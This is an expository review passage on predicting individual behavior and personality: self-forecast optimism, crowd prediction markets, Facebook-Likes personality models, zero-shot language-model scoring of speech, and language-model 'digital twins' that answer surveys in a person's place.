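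Poon and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Poon in which one factor mainly changed students' forecasts and another mainly changed their behavior. The students estimated how likely they were to take part in a future web survey for another student's research project. Some learned that their participation was crucial to the project, and others that it would help. Calling participation crucial strengthened students' intentions and raised their forecasts, but had relatively little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey substantially raised participation, but barely changed the forecasts of students who knew about it.

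Poon and colleagues ran several tests of the natural explanation that people forget about obstacles when they make plans, and it failed each one.

- They had some participants rate likely obstacles and competing demands before making a forecast. These people were no less optimistic than those who made the forecast first.
- They asked the telephone respondents to rate the obstacles again three months later. The average was 6.0 out of 10, compared with 5.8 beforehand, so people had not underestimated how much would get in their way.
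- They built a statistical model that could give people's own ratings of obstacles whatever weight worked best. It predicted who would finish no better than people's forecasts alone.

Participants had apparently already allowed for the obstacles they could foresee. Poon and colleagues conclude that the error comes from giving too much weight to intentions. Strong intentions make action more likely, but much less so than people suppose. In the telephone survey, the stronger someone's intention, the more their forecast exceeded their actual chance of finishing. The hardware store study gives weaker support, because nearly 80 percent of the shoppers gave their intention the highest possible rating, which left little variation to study. Residents aged 40 and over were too optimistic by 38 points on average, compared with 33 for younger residents.

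Dunning's evidence suggests that people also mistakenly exempt themselves from influences they recognize in others. He and Emily Balcetis described a scene in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and asked students how likely they and other students would be to help pick them up. The students put their own chance of helping at about 90 percent, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected the rate among other students to fall from 72 percent when alone to 50 percent in a group. The actual rate fell from 50 to 23 percent. The forecasts for others were more than 20 points too high, but they came close to predicting the size of the group's effect, which the self-forecasts missed entirely.

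This is consistent with the results on obstacles. A man who expects to be busy on Saturday will think he is less likely to finish the shed, but he won't think he is less likely to help a stranger when two other people are in the room, because he doesn't believe they would affect him.

The evidence is mixed on whether reminding people of their past behavior improves their forecasts. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found that it helped people to consider their personal base rate, meaning how often they had done the thing before. But in the Wisconsin survey, Rogers and Aida had half the respondents recall whether they had voted in a recent election before predicting whether they would vote in the next. About 80 percent remembered correctly, yet the reminder made no difference: people who recalled first predicted correctly 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.3 percent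 for those who predicted first. Respondents evidently remembered their past voting, which was the better predictor, but gave it no more weight after being asked to recall it.

### Where the bias disappears

If the bias comes from people giving too much weight to their intentions, it should be weak or absent where they have no strong intention, and it should not appear at all when they predict things that happen inside them.

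How accurately people predict their own behavior also seems to depend on culture. Dunning describes a study in which children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many candies they would give to other children, then had the chance to give them a week later. Children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave as many as they had predicted, on average. Both groups predicted their peers' behavior accurately. Most of the other evidence comes from North America, so an average bias of 30 or 40 points may not apply elsewhere.

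People judge their own anxiety, doubt and other inner states better than outside observers do, as Vazire's asymmetry model predicts. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, she explains that others have a hard time judging our thoughts and feelings, while we have a hard time seeing our own behavior objectively. An algorithm that uses only outward behavior has the same difficulty judging inner states as a friend does.

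The largest test of outside observers, however, found that they can be too optimistic as well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where anyone can open a market on a yes-or-no question and others bet on it with play money. In these markets, people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The price of a "yes" is in effect the crowd's estimate of its probability. The earlier evidence implied that a crowd of strangers rewarded for accuracy should not be influenced by the person's hopes.

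In prediction markets about people's own behavior, the final prices averaged 49.4 percent, but only 45.0 percent of the questions ended in a yes. In markets about outside events, which other users had created, the gap was only 0.9 points. The crowd's error was larger when the outcome was still in doubt, with final prices between 20 and 80 percent averaging 9.4 points too high.

The excess arose from what observers did on the first day, when nearly every market was at the default price of 50 percent. They lowered the price by an average of 4.5 points in markets about outside events, toward the rate at which such events happen, but by only 0.8 points in markets about people's own goals. The excess was as large or larger in markets where the people who asked the questions never traded, so their bets on themselves did not cause it.

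Observers did apply something like a base rate when the question named an outcome the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill or breaking a streak. The markets on these questions ended at an average price of 27.7 percent, and 27.2 percent of the outcomes happened. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. Observers may share the person's hopes, or they may treat a stated goal as evidence of what will happen because they have little other information. The analysis of unwanted outcomes was exploratory and covered only 294 markets, so its result is tentative.

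The laboratory peers who beat people's own forecasts had often faced the same task or seen something of the person's record, while Manifold's users mostly saw a question that already contained a plan. The markets also don't show that the crowd forecast worse than the person, because people rarely stated a probability of their own, and most left the opening price at 50 percent.

Correcting the average error of 4.4 points would be easy but would hardly improve accuracy. When Chen and colleagues fitted a correction to earlier markets and applied it to later ones, it reduced the average squared error by only 1.5 percent, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. The prices' main weakness was that they separated successes from failures less well than prices in other markets did. The person's earlier record, which anyone could look up, added no detectable information to the price. Often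 the person's own trading moved prices toward the eventual outcome. It supplied 38 percent of the total movement in that direction, much of it in the final day, when she may have known how the draft was going and could still decide whether to finish it.

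## Personality judged from online traces and language

The bettors on Manifold had little information besides a stated plan. A person's online record contains far more, and researchers have mostly used such records to predict personality rather than single acts. They usually predict the Big Five traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compare the predictions with the person's own scores on a questionnaire.

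The best-known result comes from a 2015 study of Facebook users. Its finding about spouses was narrower than the claim it is often cited to prove, that a computer can know someone better than her spouse does. In a less famous comparison, the model sometimes did better than people's own ratings.

### From Likes to a trait score

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel set out the method in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). More than 58,000 volunteers had taken psychological tests through a Facebook app and shared their Likes, which are endorsements of pages about things such as bands, brands and hobbies. The researchers made a table of users and pages, entering 1 where a user liked a page and 0 otherwise. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, they condensed about 55,000 Likes into 100 components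 by combining pages with similar audiences. They then used the components to predict each trait.

The model predicted group membership well. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it correctly identified which was which about 85 percent of the time. It predicted personality less well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.43 with questionnaire scores.

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, applied a penalized regression directly to the table of Likes. For each trait, the model has a baseline and a weight for each page:

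predicted extraversion = baseline + sum of the weights of the pages she likes

If the baseline is 3.2 and the weights are +0.3 for a nightclub's page and −0.2 for a chess club's, someone who likes only those two pages gets a 3.3.

The difficulty is that with tens of thousands of pages, an ordinary regression can fit the volunteers' scores by exploiting coincidences. If a village bakery has two fans and both happen to be shy, the regression will treat liking the bakery as a sign of shyness. A penalized regression instead chooses the weights that minimize

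sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the absolute weights

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A page gets a weight only if it reduces the errors by enough to pay for itself, so most pages end up with a weight of zero.

Youyou and colleagues also used cross-validation, which means testing a model on people it was not fitted to. They divided the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the model to nine and predicted the scores of the tenth, then repeated this until they had predicted the scores of every group. They therefore never used a volunteer's own questionnaire to predict that volunteer's score.

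### What the 2015 study found about spouses

In the study, 86,220 volunteers rated themselves on a 100-item questionnaire. Averaged over the five traits, the model's predictions correlated 0.56 with these self-ratings for someone with 227 Likes, the average number at the time. Ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends correlated 0.49 with the self-ratings.

According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed 10 Likes to predict someone's personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse.

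Youyou and colleagues set these thresholds using accuracy figures for each kind of judge from an earlier meta-analysis of how well other people's ratings match self-ratings. They did not test the model against the volunteers' own spouses. Spouses averaged 0.58 in the meta-analysis, so for a user with the average number of Likes, the model was slightly less accurate than the average spouse, though the difference could be due to chance.

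For people with more than about 300 Likes, the model matched self-ratings better than the average spouse had in other studies. For a typical user, the model and the average spouse were about equally accurate. These averages don't show that the model would beat a particular spouse, who may be much more or less perceptive than average.

Much of the publicity left this out. Science News' *Using Facebook 'likes,' computer pegs people's personalities* began by suggesting that a computer program may know you better than "even your spouse", and gave the 300-Like threshold only later. The Stanford Graduate School of Business wrote, "Only a person's spouse came close to matching the computer's results", but for the average user, the spouse was more accurate than the computer.

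An accuracy of 0.56 is also high for this kind of model. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of predictions from social media, with correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Youyou and colleagues adjusted their correlations for errors in the questionnaires, which explains some of the difference, and their unusually large sample may explain more of it.

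### Was the contest with friends fair?

The model had the advantage, described earlier, of learning from the same kind of ratings that served as the criterion. It also used the same weights for everybody, whereas a different friend rated each volunteer. If Greg's friend gives top marks freely and Hana's friend never does, Greg will get higher ratings than Hana even if they are equally outgoing. Such differences between raters lower the friends' correlation even if each friend is good at telling which of their own acquaintances is more outgoing.

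Another common complaint is that the friends' questionnaire was too short. The volunteers rated themselves on 100 items, but the human judges used a version with only 10, or two per trait (Stanford University, 2015). Short questionnaires give noisier scores, which lowers correlations.

Youyou and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing the friends' correlation by the square root of the reliability of each questionnaire. Suppose the long questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85 and the short one 0.5, and the friends' unadjusted correlation is 0.32. The adjusted figure is

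0.32 ÷ √(0.85 × 0.5) = 0.49

For the model, they adjusted only for errors in the self-ratings. On the same assumptions, an unadjusted correlation of 0.52 becomes 0.52 ÷ √0.85, or 0.56. The adjustment therefore raised the friends' correlation more than the model's, and the gap would have been wider without it.

But the adjustment corrects only for noise. A friend may know that Hana is quiet at parties but forceful in meetings, and two questions about extraversion may not let the friend report that. The 100-item questionnaire covered more sides of each trait, and the model learned to predict the full score. The friends might have done better with the longer form, but nobody knows by how much.

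The predictions of two models built from separate halves of the Likes also agreed more closely (a correlation of 0.62) than the judgments of two friends of the same person (0.38). This is weak evidence that the models were more accurate. Two friends may disagree because they see different sides of someone, while models trained on the same self-ratings can agree because they produce the same errors.

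### When the model's score predicted more than the self-rating

These results can't show whether a model knows people better than they know themselves, because accuracy was measured against people's own ratings. To test that, Youyou and colleagues used 13 other outcomes and traits. They compared how well each could be predicted from the volunteers' Big Five scores as rated by the volunteers themselves, by their friends and by the model.

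| Comparison with the person's own ratings | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Model's scores predicted better | Substance use, field of study, size of social network, activity on Facebook |
| About equal | Political attitudes, other characteristics of the social network |
| Person's own ratings predicted better | The rest, including life satisfaction, depression and impulsivity |

The model's scores also predicted better than the friends' ratings did for every outcome except life satisfaction.

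It is impressive that the model ever beat the self-ratings, since most of the outcomes were self-reported, which favors self-ratings. But it beat only predictions made from people's self-rated personality, not the people themselves. For example, it predicted students' field of study better than their self-rated personality did, but asking the students directly would have been much more accurate.

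Another, simpler explanation than superior insight into personality is that the model's "openness" score, a weighted sum of Likes, also contains a lot of information about age, education, social class and interests. If art students like pages about galleries, and liking those pages raises the openness score, the score will help to identify art students whether or not it measures openness well. A self-rating of openness contains much less of this extra information. This explanation is especially plausible for network size and activity on Facebook, because the Likes came from the same website.

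A better test would use a record of behavior independent of both the model's data and people's own reports, such as Vazire and Mehl's audio recordings. Still, self-ratings did best on life satisfaction and depression, as Vazire's asymmetry model would predict, since both are largely matters of how someone feels.

### Scoring speech without any training

A model like Youyou and colleagues' needs questionnaire answers from thousands of people. With a large language model, a researcher can skip this step by pasting in what someone wrote and asking for a personality score. This is called zero-shot scoring because the model sees no scored examples. In an early test on Facebook posts, Peters and Matz found that scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated 0.29 with self-ratings on average (*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, 2023).

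The most favorable evidence since then comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They studied more than 160 people in two groups, one that said whatever came to mind and one that recorded short daily video diaries. Seven commercial language models read the transcripts and answered personality questions as each speaker would. The models' scores agreed with self-ratings about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. The scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health.

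The scores agreed best with self-ratings when Wright and colleagues averaged them across all seven models. Averaging helps because each model makes some errors that the others don't. If the models are equally accurate and their scores all correlate ρ with one another, averaging k of them multiplies the correlation with self-ratings by

√(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ))

With seven models and a ρ of 0.65, the factor is about 1.2, so a correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.48. Adding more models raises the correlation only slightly, because averaging cannot remove the errors they share.

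The University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, reports that the AI's scores often matched self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did. It later says that the study did not compare the AI with friends or family. The benchmark was the level of agreement found in other research, as it was for spouses in 2015. The announcement also leaves open whether AI could predict major life outcomes better than self-reports do, so the study is not evidence that language models know people better than people know themselves.

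Many of the same researchers went back to the diaries in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026). This time six models rated psychological problems, such as negative emotion and disinhibition, for 108 people. The models' averaged ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the participants' own daily reports, and 0.61 for negative emotion. For changes from day to day, the average correlation was lower, at 0.28.

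### Why interviews gave much weaker results

A larger study, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), found almost no agreement between language models' scores and self-ratings. The researchers interviewed 555 American adults, including firefighters, injured people and first-year students, and analyzed the 518 who had completed a 10-item personality questionnaire. The highest correlation for any model was 0.27, on the item "tends to be lazy". The highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and some correlations were negative.

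Some of the predictions look much better when judged by average error, which can be low simply because people's scores vary little. GPT-4.1 mini's predictions of openness were off by an average of 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Predicting the mean score for everyone would have given an error of about 0.5, because openness scores had a standard deviation of only 0.63.

The two research groups used quite different material:

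| | Diaries (Ringwald and colleagues) | Interviews (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 108 | 518 |
| Occasions | About 15 days each | One session |
| Words per person | About 1,800 | About 2,950 |
| Topic | The most significant event of the day | Set questions, many about stressful experiences |
| Scores | Average of six models | Each model separately |
| Self-report | 81 items every day | 10 items once |
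| Correlation by trait or problem | 0.32 to 0.61 | −0.10 to 0.25 |

The last row is not a like-for-like comparison, because the targets differ and Ringwald and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for chance variation between days. But the gap is large, and the amount of text can't explain it, since the interviews were longer. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 mini on only the first part of each interview. Correlations were close to zero for most traits with 100 words and higher with 1,000, but the full transcript didn't raise them further.

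The number of occasions is a more promising explanation. In the published version of the study, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), one participant described a week full of recruitment events and outings with friends. The model rated this person's extraversion 4.5 out of 5, while the self-rating was 2.0, apparently because the model treated a busy week as a sign of a sociable personality. Two weeks of diaries would be more likely to include some quiet evenings.

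The question people are asked probably matters as well. If every firefighter has to describe a frightening incident, their answers will differ partly because they attended different incidents. People who pick their own topic reveal something about themselves by what they choose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the difference between set questions and free narratives partly explains why Wright and colleagues got better results.

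Other differences explain less than one might expect:

- A 10-item questionnaire is a noisy criterion. Zhu and colleagues estimate its reliability at 0.69 for conscientiousness, but adjusting for this raises the best trait correlation from 0.25 to just 0.30.
- The researchers deleted common words before the models read the interviews. Standard lists of such words include "not", so "I am not outgoing" may have lost its meaning. But a follow-up kept the interviews in conversational form and used a newer model, GPT-5 mini, and its best correlation was only 0.16.
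- Averaging several models would have helped a little. By the formula above, it might raise a correlation of 0.25 to 0.30.

### Training on the interviews

That follow-up, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), had much more success with training. After GPT-4.1 mini was trained on interviews and scores from about 80 percent of the participants, its predictions for the rest correlated up to 0.72 with self-rated conscientiousness and up to 0.63 with self-rated agreeableness. It still could not predict openness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found that agreement with self-reports was lowest for zero-shot models and higher for more customized ones.

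But the figure of 0.72 needs confirmation. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a model trained on over 3 million job-interview transcripts that reached an average correlation of only 0.37. Zhu and colleagues had about 414 people to train on and tested their model on a single group of about 104. In an earlier analysis of the same interviews, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025), every correlation was below 0.26, including those for trained models. One of the methods was a regression on an OpenAI model's numerical summaries of the text. In the 2026 paper, a regression on summaries from the same OpenAI model reached 0.48 for conscientiousness.

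The trained models may also have learned to recognize groups of participants rather than signs of personality. The participants came from five earlier studies, each with its own questions, so it is easy to tell from a transcript whether the speaker is a firefighter, a student or a patient with multiple sclerosis. If these groups differ in their average self-ratings, a model can do well by predicting the average for the speaker's group. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of people used to train the regression, the average correlation was 0.31 with 82 people and 0.27 with 414, which fits this explanation. A model learning subtle signs of personality should improve with more examples, whereas a few dozen people may be enough to learn how firefighters differ from students. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the correlation did not rise because they did not tune the regression for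 each sample size. Calculating the correlations separately within each group would help to test these explanations, because if a model had learned only the group averages, its correlations would be near zero.

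## Language models that answer surveys as a particular person

Zhu and colleagues had language models sum up an interview in a few personality scores. A digital twin is a language model that is given similar material about a person and answers a questionnaire item by item in their place. Researchers can therefore use the same twin to answer questions about the person's politics, their job or how they would split five dollars with a stranger.

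The best-known test comes from Park and colleagues, whose 1,052 participants also supplied the two-week retest described earlier. (Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which develops such simulations.) The 2024 version of their paper became famous for reporting that the twins were 85 percent accurate. This is normalized accuracy, measured relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers on the retest, not the share of questions the twins got right. In the revised version, the best twins that needed no training reach 92 percent on this measure, compared with 75 percent for predicting the most common answer.

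### What goes into the prompt

An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours. It used a shortened script from the American Voices Project, which interviews people across the United States about their lives. The interview started with the person's life story and went on to family, work, health, money, politics and religion. The AI also made up its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, played five economic games for money and took part in five short experiments.

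The twin itself is only a prompt to a language model, in this case Claude Opus 5.5. The prompt contains some of the participant's data, an instruction to answer exactly as this person would, and up to four questions with their answer options. Park and colleagues made five twins of each participant, which differed only in the data:

- five demographic facts (age, gender, race, political ideology and party)
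- a paragraph the participant had written about herself
- her other survey answers
- her interview transcript
- both the survey answers and the transcript, which makes what I'll call the combined twin

The researchers removed the questions they were asking from the survey record so that the prompt wouldn't contain the right answers. For personality, they removed every question about the same trait. Other closely related questions could stay in. For example, when a twin had to predict whether a woman thinks sex before marriage is wrong, its prompt included her answer to the same question about 14- to 16-year-olds.

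Interviews needed a different check because people can answer a survey question during the interview, before they see it in the survey. The researchers had a language model compare all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and checked the results by hand. They found 27 survey questions with a near-duplicate in the interview and dropped them, leaving 150. One was about the participant's star sign, which could be worked out because the interviewer had asked for her date of birth. With those questions included, the interview twins' accuracy would have been 72.4 percent instead of 69.4 percent.

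### Two-thirds of the way from the modal answer

The table shows how often each predictor matched participants' answers to the 150 remaining questions. The last two columns use the formulas from the discussion of retests.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | Below zero |
| Modal answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin: self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
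| Twin: demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin: survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin: interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Combined twin | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants' retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

For the combined twin, the calculations are

72.8 ÷ 79.5 = 92 percent

(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 ÷ 20.2 = 67 percent

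The second figure is more important and, though lower than the first, still shows that these twins capture a good deal about individuals. Predictions from demographics and self-descriptions are barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, whereas an interview or a set of survey answers closes half the gap.

The most common answer has a slight advantage in this comparison because it comes from the participants' own answers. When Park and colleagues instead used the most common answers from the public 2022 survey, those answers were right 56.3 percent of the time on the 132 questions they could compare.

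A different feature of the design favors the twins. The retest compares answers given two weeks apart, but the survey answers in a twin's prompt come from the same round as the answers it has to predict. If someone felt gloomy that week, it probably affected both sets of answers. When the researchers scored the twins against the second round, the combined twin's accuracy fell from 72.8 to 70.7 percent, while the demographic twin's barely changed. If the modal answer does equally well in both rounds, the combined twin closes 56 percent of the gap between the modal answer and the retest, rather than 67 percent.

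No twin matched people's answers as closely as the people's own earlier answers did. The study did not test how well friends or spouses could predict those answers, so it can't show whether the twins would do better than they would.

### What training on other people adds

Park and colleagues tested gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. For each survey question, they trained a separate model on other participants' data to predict the answer from demographics and answers to the remaining questions. These models used no language model and did about as well as the combined twin.

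Unlike the trees, a twin can predict a person's answer to a new question before anyone has been surveyed on it. When the trees had 25 people's answers to learn from, they were right only 57.6 percent of the time, which is worse than always predicting the most common answer. They needed about 200 people's answers to match the interview twin and about 840 to match the combined twin.

Language models are also better at using interviews. When the researchers converted each transcript into a numerical summary and trained the trees on it, their accuracy was 61.6 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for the twin with the full transcript.

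The most accurate predictor combined both approaches. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a language model that anyone can download, on other participants' interviews, survey records and answers, which raised its accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. Training the same model on the exact questions helped very little when it had only demographic facts about each person, and its accuracy reached just 62.2 percent.

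A further test compared the twins with a generic twin, a prompt with no personal data. The demographic twins matched the generic twin's answer 75 percent of the time, but the real person's only 61 percent of the time. The combined twins matched the generic twin 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent of the time. So the demographic twins mostly gave the model's standard answer, while the combined twins often departed from it toward the person's own answer.

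The researchers also asked some twins for the probability of each answer. They scored these probabilities by squared error, as in the study of household projects, and compared them with a forecast that used the sample's base rates. Compared with that forecast, the error was 28 percent lower for the combined twin, 21 percent lower for the interview twin, and 3 percent lower for the demographic twin.

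### Where the 85 percent came from

The 85 percent figure in the 2024 version was for interview twins that used GPT-4o, an older model. It covered the full set of questions, including those with near-duplicates in the interview. On the 150 questions left after those are removed, the same twins are right 65.6 percent of the time, which is a normalized accuracy of 83 percent. They close only 31 percent of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the accuracy of people's own retest answers.

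| In the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Switching to a newer model raised the scores of every kind of twin by about four points, including the one with almost no personal data. The interview twin still led the demographic twin by about nine points. This suggests that on these questions the newer model is mainly better at predicting what people typically answer, and not much better at using an interview to predict a particular person's answers.

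The variety of the answers fits this explanation. Park and colleagues report that GPT-4o's demographic twins varied almost as much as real people, but Opus 5.5's had only 70 percent of the participants' spread. Even the combined twins had only 87 percent. A predictor that sticks to typical answers is right more often but gives less information about who is unusual.

Low variety also exaggerates differences between conditions when researchers use twins to stand in for a group. In the five experiments, these differences, relative to the spread of answers, were typically 4.9 times as large among the combined twins as among the participants. The twins' smaller spread explains a little over a third of that exaggeration, and larger raw differences between the conditions explain the rest.

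The older twins also required extra steps. The researchers gave GPT-4o notes on each participant from the viewpoint of different social sciences, and had it reason through every answer option. Opus 5.5 did equally well without these steps.

### From a transcript to an answer

Park and colleagues identify two ways a model can use an interview. The first is retrieval, where the participant has already given the answer while talking about something else. A man who tells the interviewer that he is too ill to work has answered a survey question about whether he has a job. The second is inference. A full-time student probably has no boss, and a woman who calls herself "very liberal or progressive" probably opposes the death penalty.

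To find out how often each was possible, the researchers had Opus 5.5 read 200 participants' transcripts and look for the answers to all 150 survey questions. On average, participants had stated the answer outright for 10.5 percent of the questions, and the model could infer it with reasonable confidence for another 31 percent. Most of these questions were about facts or how participants described themselves. For questions about political and moral attitudes, only about a quarter of the answers were stated or could be inferred.

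On the remaining 59 percent of questions, the interview twins were still about five points more accurate than the demographic twins. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this contributes:

0.59 × 5 ≈ 3 points

The interview twins' total lead was nine points, so about two-thirds of it came from questions whose answers participants had given or clearly implied. A friend who remembered the whole conversation could presumably predict those answers about as well. The other third is harder to explain, but it may come from many weak clues, none of which was enough for Opus 5.5 to count the answer as implied.

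Accuracy also varies with the type of question. The next table uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, given how common each answer is. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Type of question | Survey twin | Interview twin | Combined twin | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
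| Self-descriptions | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Facts and behaviors | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Interviews are better than survey answers for learning about someone's circumstances, but worse for learning about their opinions. On attitudes, the interview twins' accuracy was at most half the participants' own consistency. A twin is therefore likely to predict a person's values less well than its overall accuracy suggests.

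When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each two-hour interview transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. A 24-minute interview might not work as well, though, because the remaining fragments came from all parts of the conversation, and a short interview might never reach politics or religion.

They also replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but removed the participants' way of speaking. With the summaries, the twins' accuracy was 68.7 percent. The twins evidently relied on what people told the interviewer and hardly at all on how they said it.

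### Personality

For personality, Park and colleagues emphasize the profile correlation, calculated here over each person's five traits. It was 0.86 for the combined twins and 0.95 for the retest. But it was 0.73 even for the demographic twins, because people tend to have similar profiles. Most rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, for example.

The average error is a clearer measure. On a scale from 1 to 5, predicting the average score for every person was off by 0.65 points, and so were the demographic twins. The interview twins were off by 0.57, the survey twins by 0.49 and the combined twins by 0.47, compared with 0.30 for the retest. The combined twins thus closed about half the gap in error between the average score and the retest, and the interview twins less than a quarter. The interview twins ordered a person's traits as well as the survey twins did, but they exaggerated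 the differences between the person's high and low traits and misjudged the person's average level by more.

The correlation across people allows comparison with the studies of diaries and Facebook Likes. The interview twins' trait scores correlated 0.56 with self-ratings, or 0.61 after adjusting for noise. People's own retest correlation was 0.86. Youyou and colleagues' model also reached 0.56, but only after a similar adjustment, and it needed training on questionnaires from thousands of volunteers.

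These results are much better than those of Zhu and colleagues, whose untrained models never got above 0.25 for any trait. The interviews here were about twice as long and asked directly about stress, low mood and relationships. For neuroticism, participants had given or implied the answers to 84 percent of the items. The questionnaire was also longer, which makes the scores less noisy, and the language model was newer. No study has varied these differences one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most.

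### Games with real money

In the economic games, participants' choices affected how much they might earn. They decided how much of $5 to give to another participant, how much money to entrust to a partner, how much to return when a partner trusted them, and how much to pay into a common fund. They also played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | Average error (lower is better) | Correlation across people |
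|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 | – |
| Average choice for everyone | 0.28 | None |
| Twin: demographics | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Twin: interview | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Combined twin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Language model fine-tuned on demographics | 0.25 | None |
| Participants' retest | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Richer data did not reduce the error. The demographic twins' error of 0.27 is too close to the average choice's 0.28 to count as an improvement. Interviews did make the twins slightly better at predicting who would be more generous, but the correlation was only 0.11, far below the retest's 0.44.

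Oddly, the fine-tuned model had a lower error than any of the twins, even though it gave every participant the same answer in each game. This is possible because the average is not the best single guess when the measure is absolute error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 64 percent of participants cooperated. Predicting 0.64 for everyone gives an error of

0.64 × 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.46

while predicting 1, or "cooperates", for everyone gives an error of just 0.36. A fixed guess of the right kind therefore outperformed every twin, which makes the twins' results look even worse than the comparison with the average choice does.

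The researchers attribute much of the problem to the model's default behavior. With no personal data, it sent half the money in the trust game and paid half into the common fund. The twins stayed close to these defaults, giving 51 to 61 percent, while real participants sent 68 percent and contributed 74 percent.

Park and colleagues call the distortion in these games hyper-rationality, by which they mean that the twins choose the more profitable option more often than people do. That description fits the common fund, where a player gets back only fifty cents of each dollar she pays in, but not the trust game. Partners in the trust game returned enough that sending everything would have earned the most on average, yet the twins sent less than people did. A tendency to split things in half explains both results.

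The interviews also contained little that could correct the model's tendencies. No participant had told the interviewer how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5 percent of cases. The researchers suggest that interviews may show the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake. People's forecasts of their own behavior similarly gave too much weight to good intentions, and a twin based on someone's own account may repeat that mistake.

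### Twins from surveys alone

Interviewing people is expensive (Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the first round), so other researchers have built twins entirely from survey data. The most widely used dataset is Twin-2K-500, which Toubia and colleagues published in 2025. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), it covers 2,058 Americans who, over four rounds, completed 19 personality tests, 11 tests of cognitive ability, 10 tests of economic preferences, 21 classic experiments on judgment and a study of what they would buy.

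To make a twin, researchers put a person's answers to 500 questions in the prompt and have the model predict their answers to 88 others. Toubia and colleagues' first twins were 71.7 percent accurate, which is about 88 percent of the 81.7 percent agreement between participants' own answers when they were asked the same questions twice.

That average hides large differences between tasks. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) looked only at the shopping questions, which show a product and its price and ask whether the person would buy it. They gave a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, each person's full survey record. It predicted their answers correctly 57 percent of the time in one round and 56 percent in the other, while random guessing would be right half the time. People gave the same answer in both rounds 85 percent of the time. Dividing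 57 by 85 gives a normalized accuracy of 67 percent, even though the model did only slightly better than chance.

Deng and colleagues developed an automated procedure that picked out seven relevant survey questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for distinctive brands, and wrote rules for when each should count. When the same model was given these rules and the answers to the seven questions instead of the full record, its accuracy rose to between 62 and 63 percent. None of three other language models did detectably better with the full record. This suggests that a long record can make it harder for a model to use the few answers that matter, but the test covered only 30 people and 20 products, and the procedure had first learned from other people's answers to similar questions.

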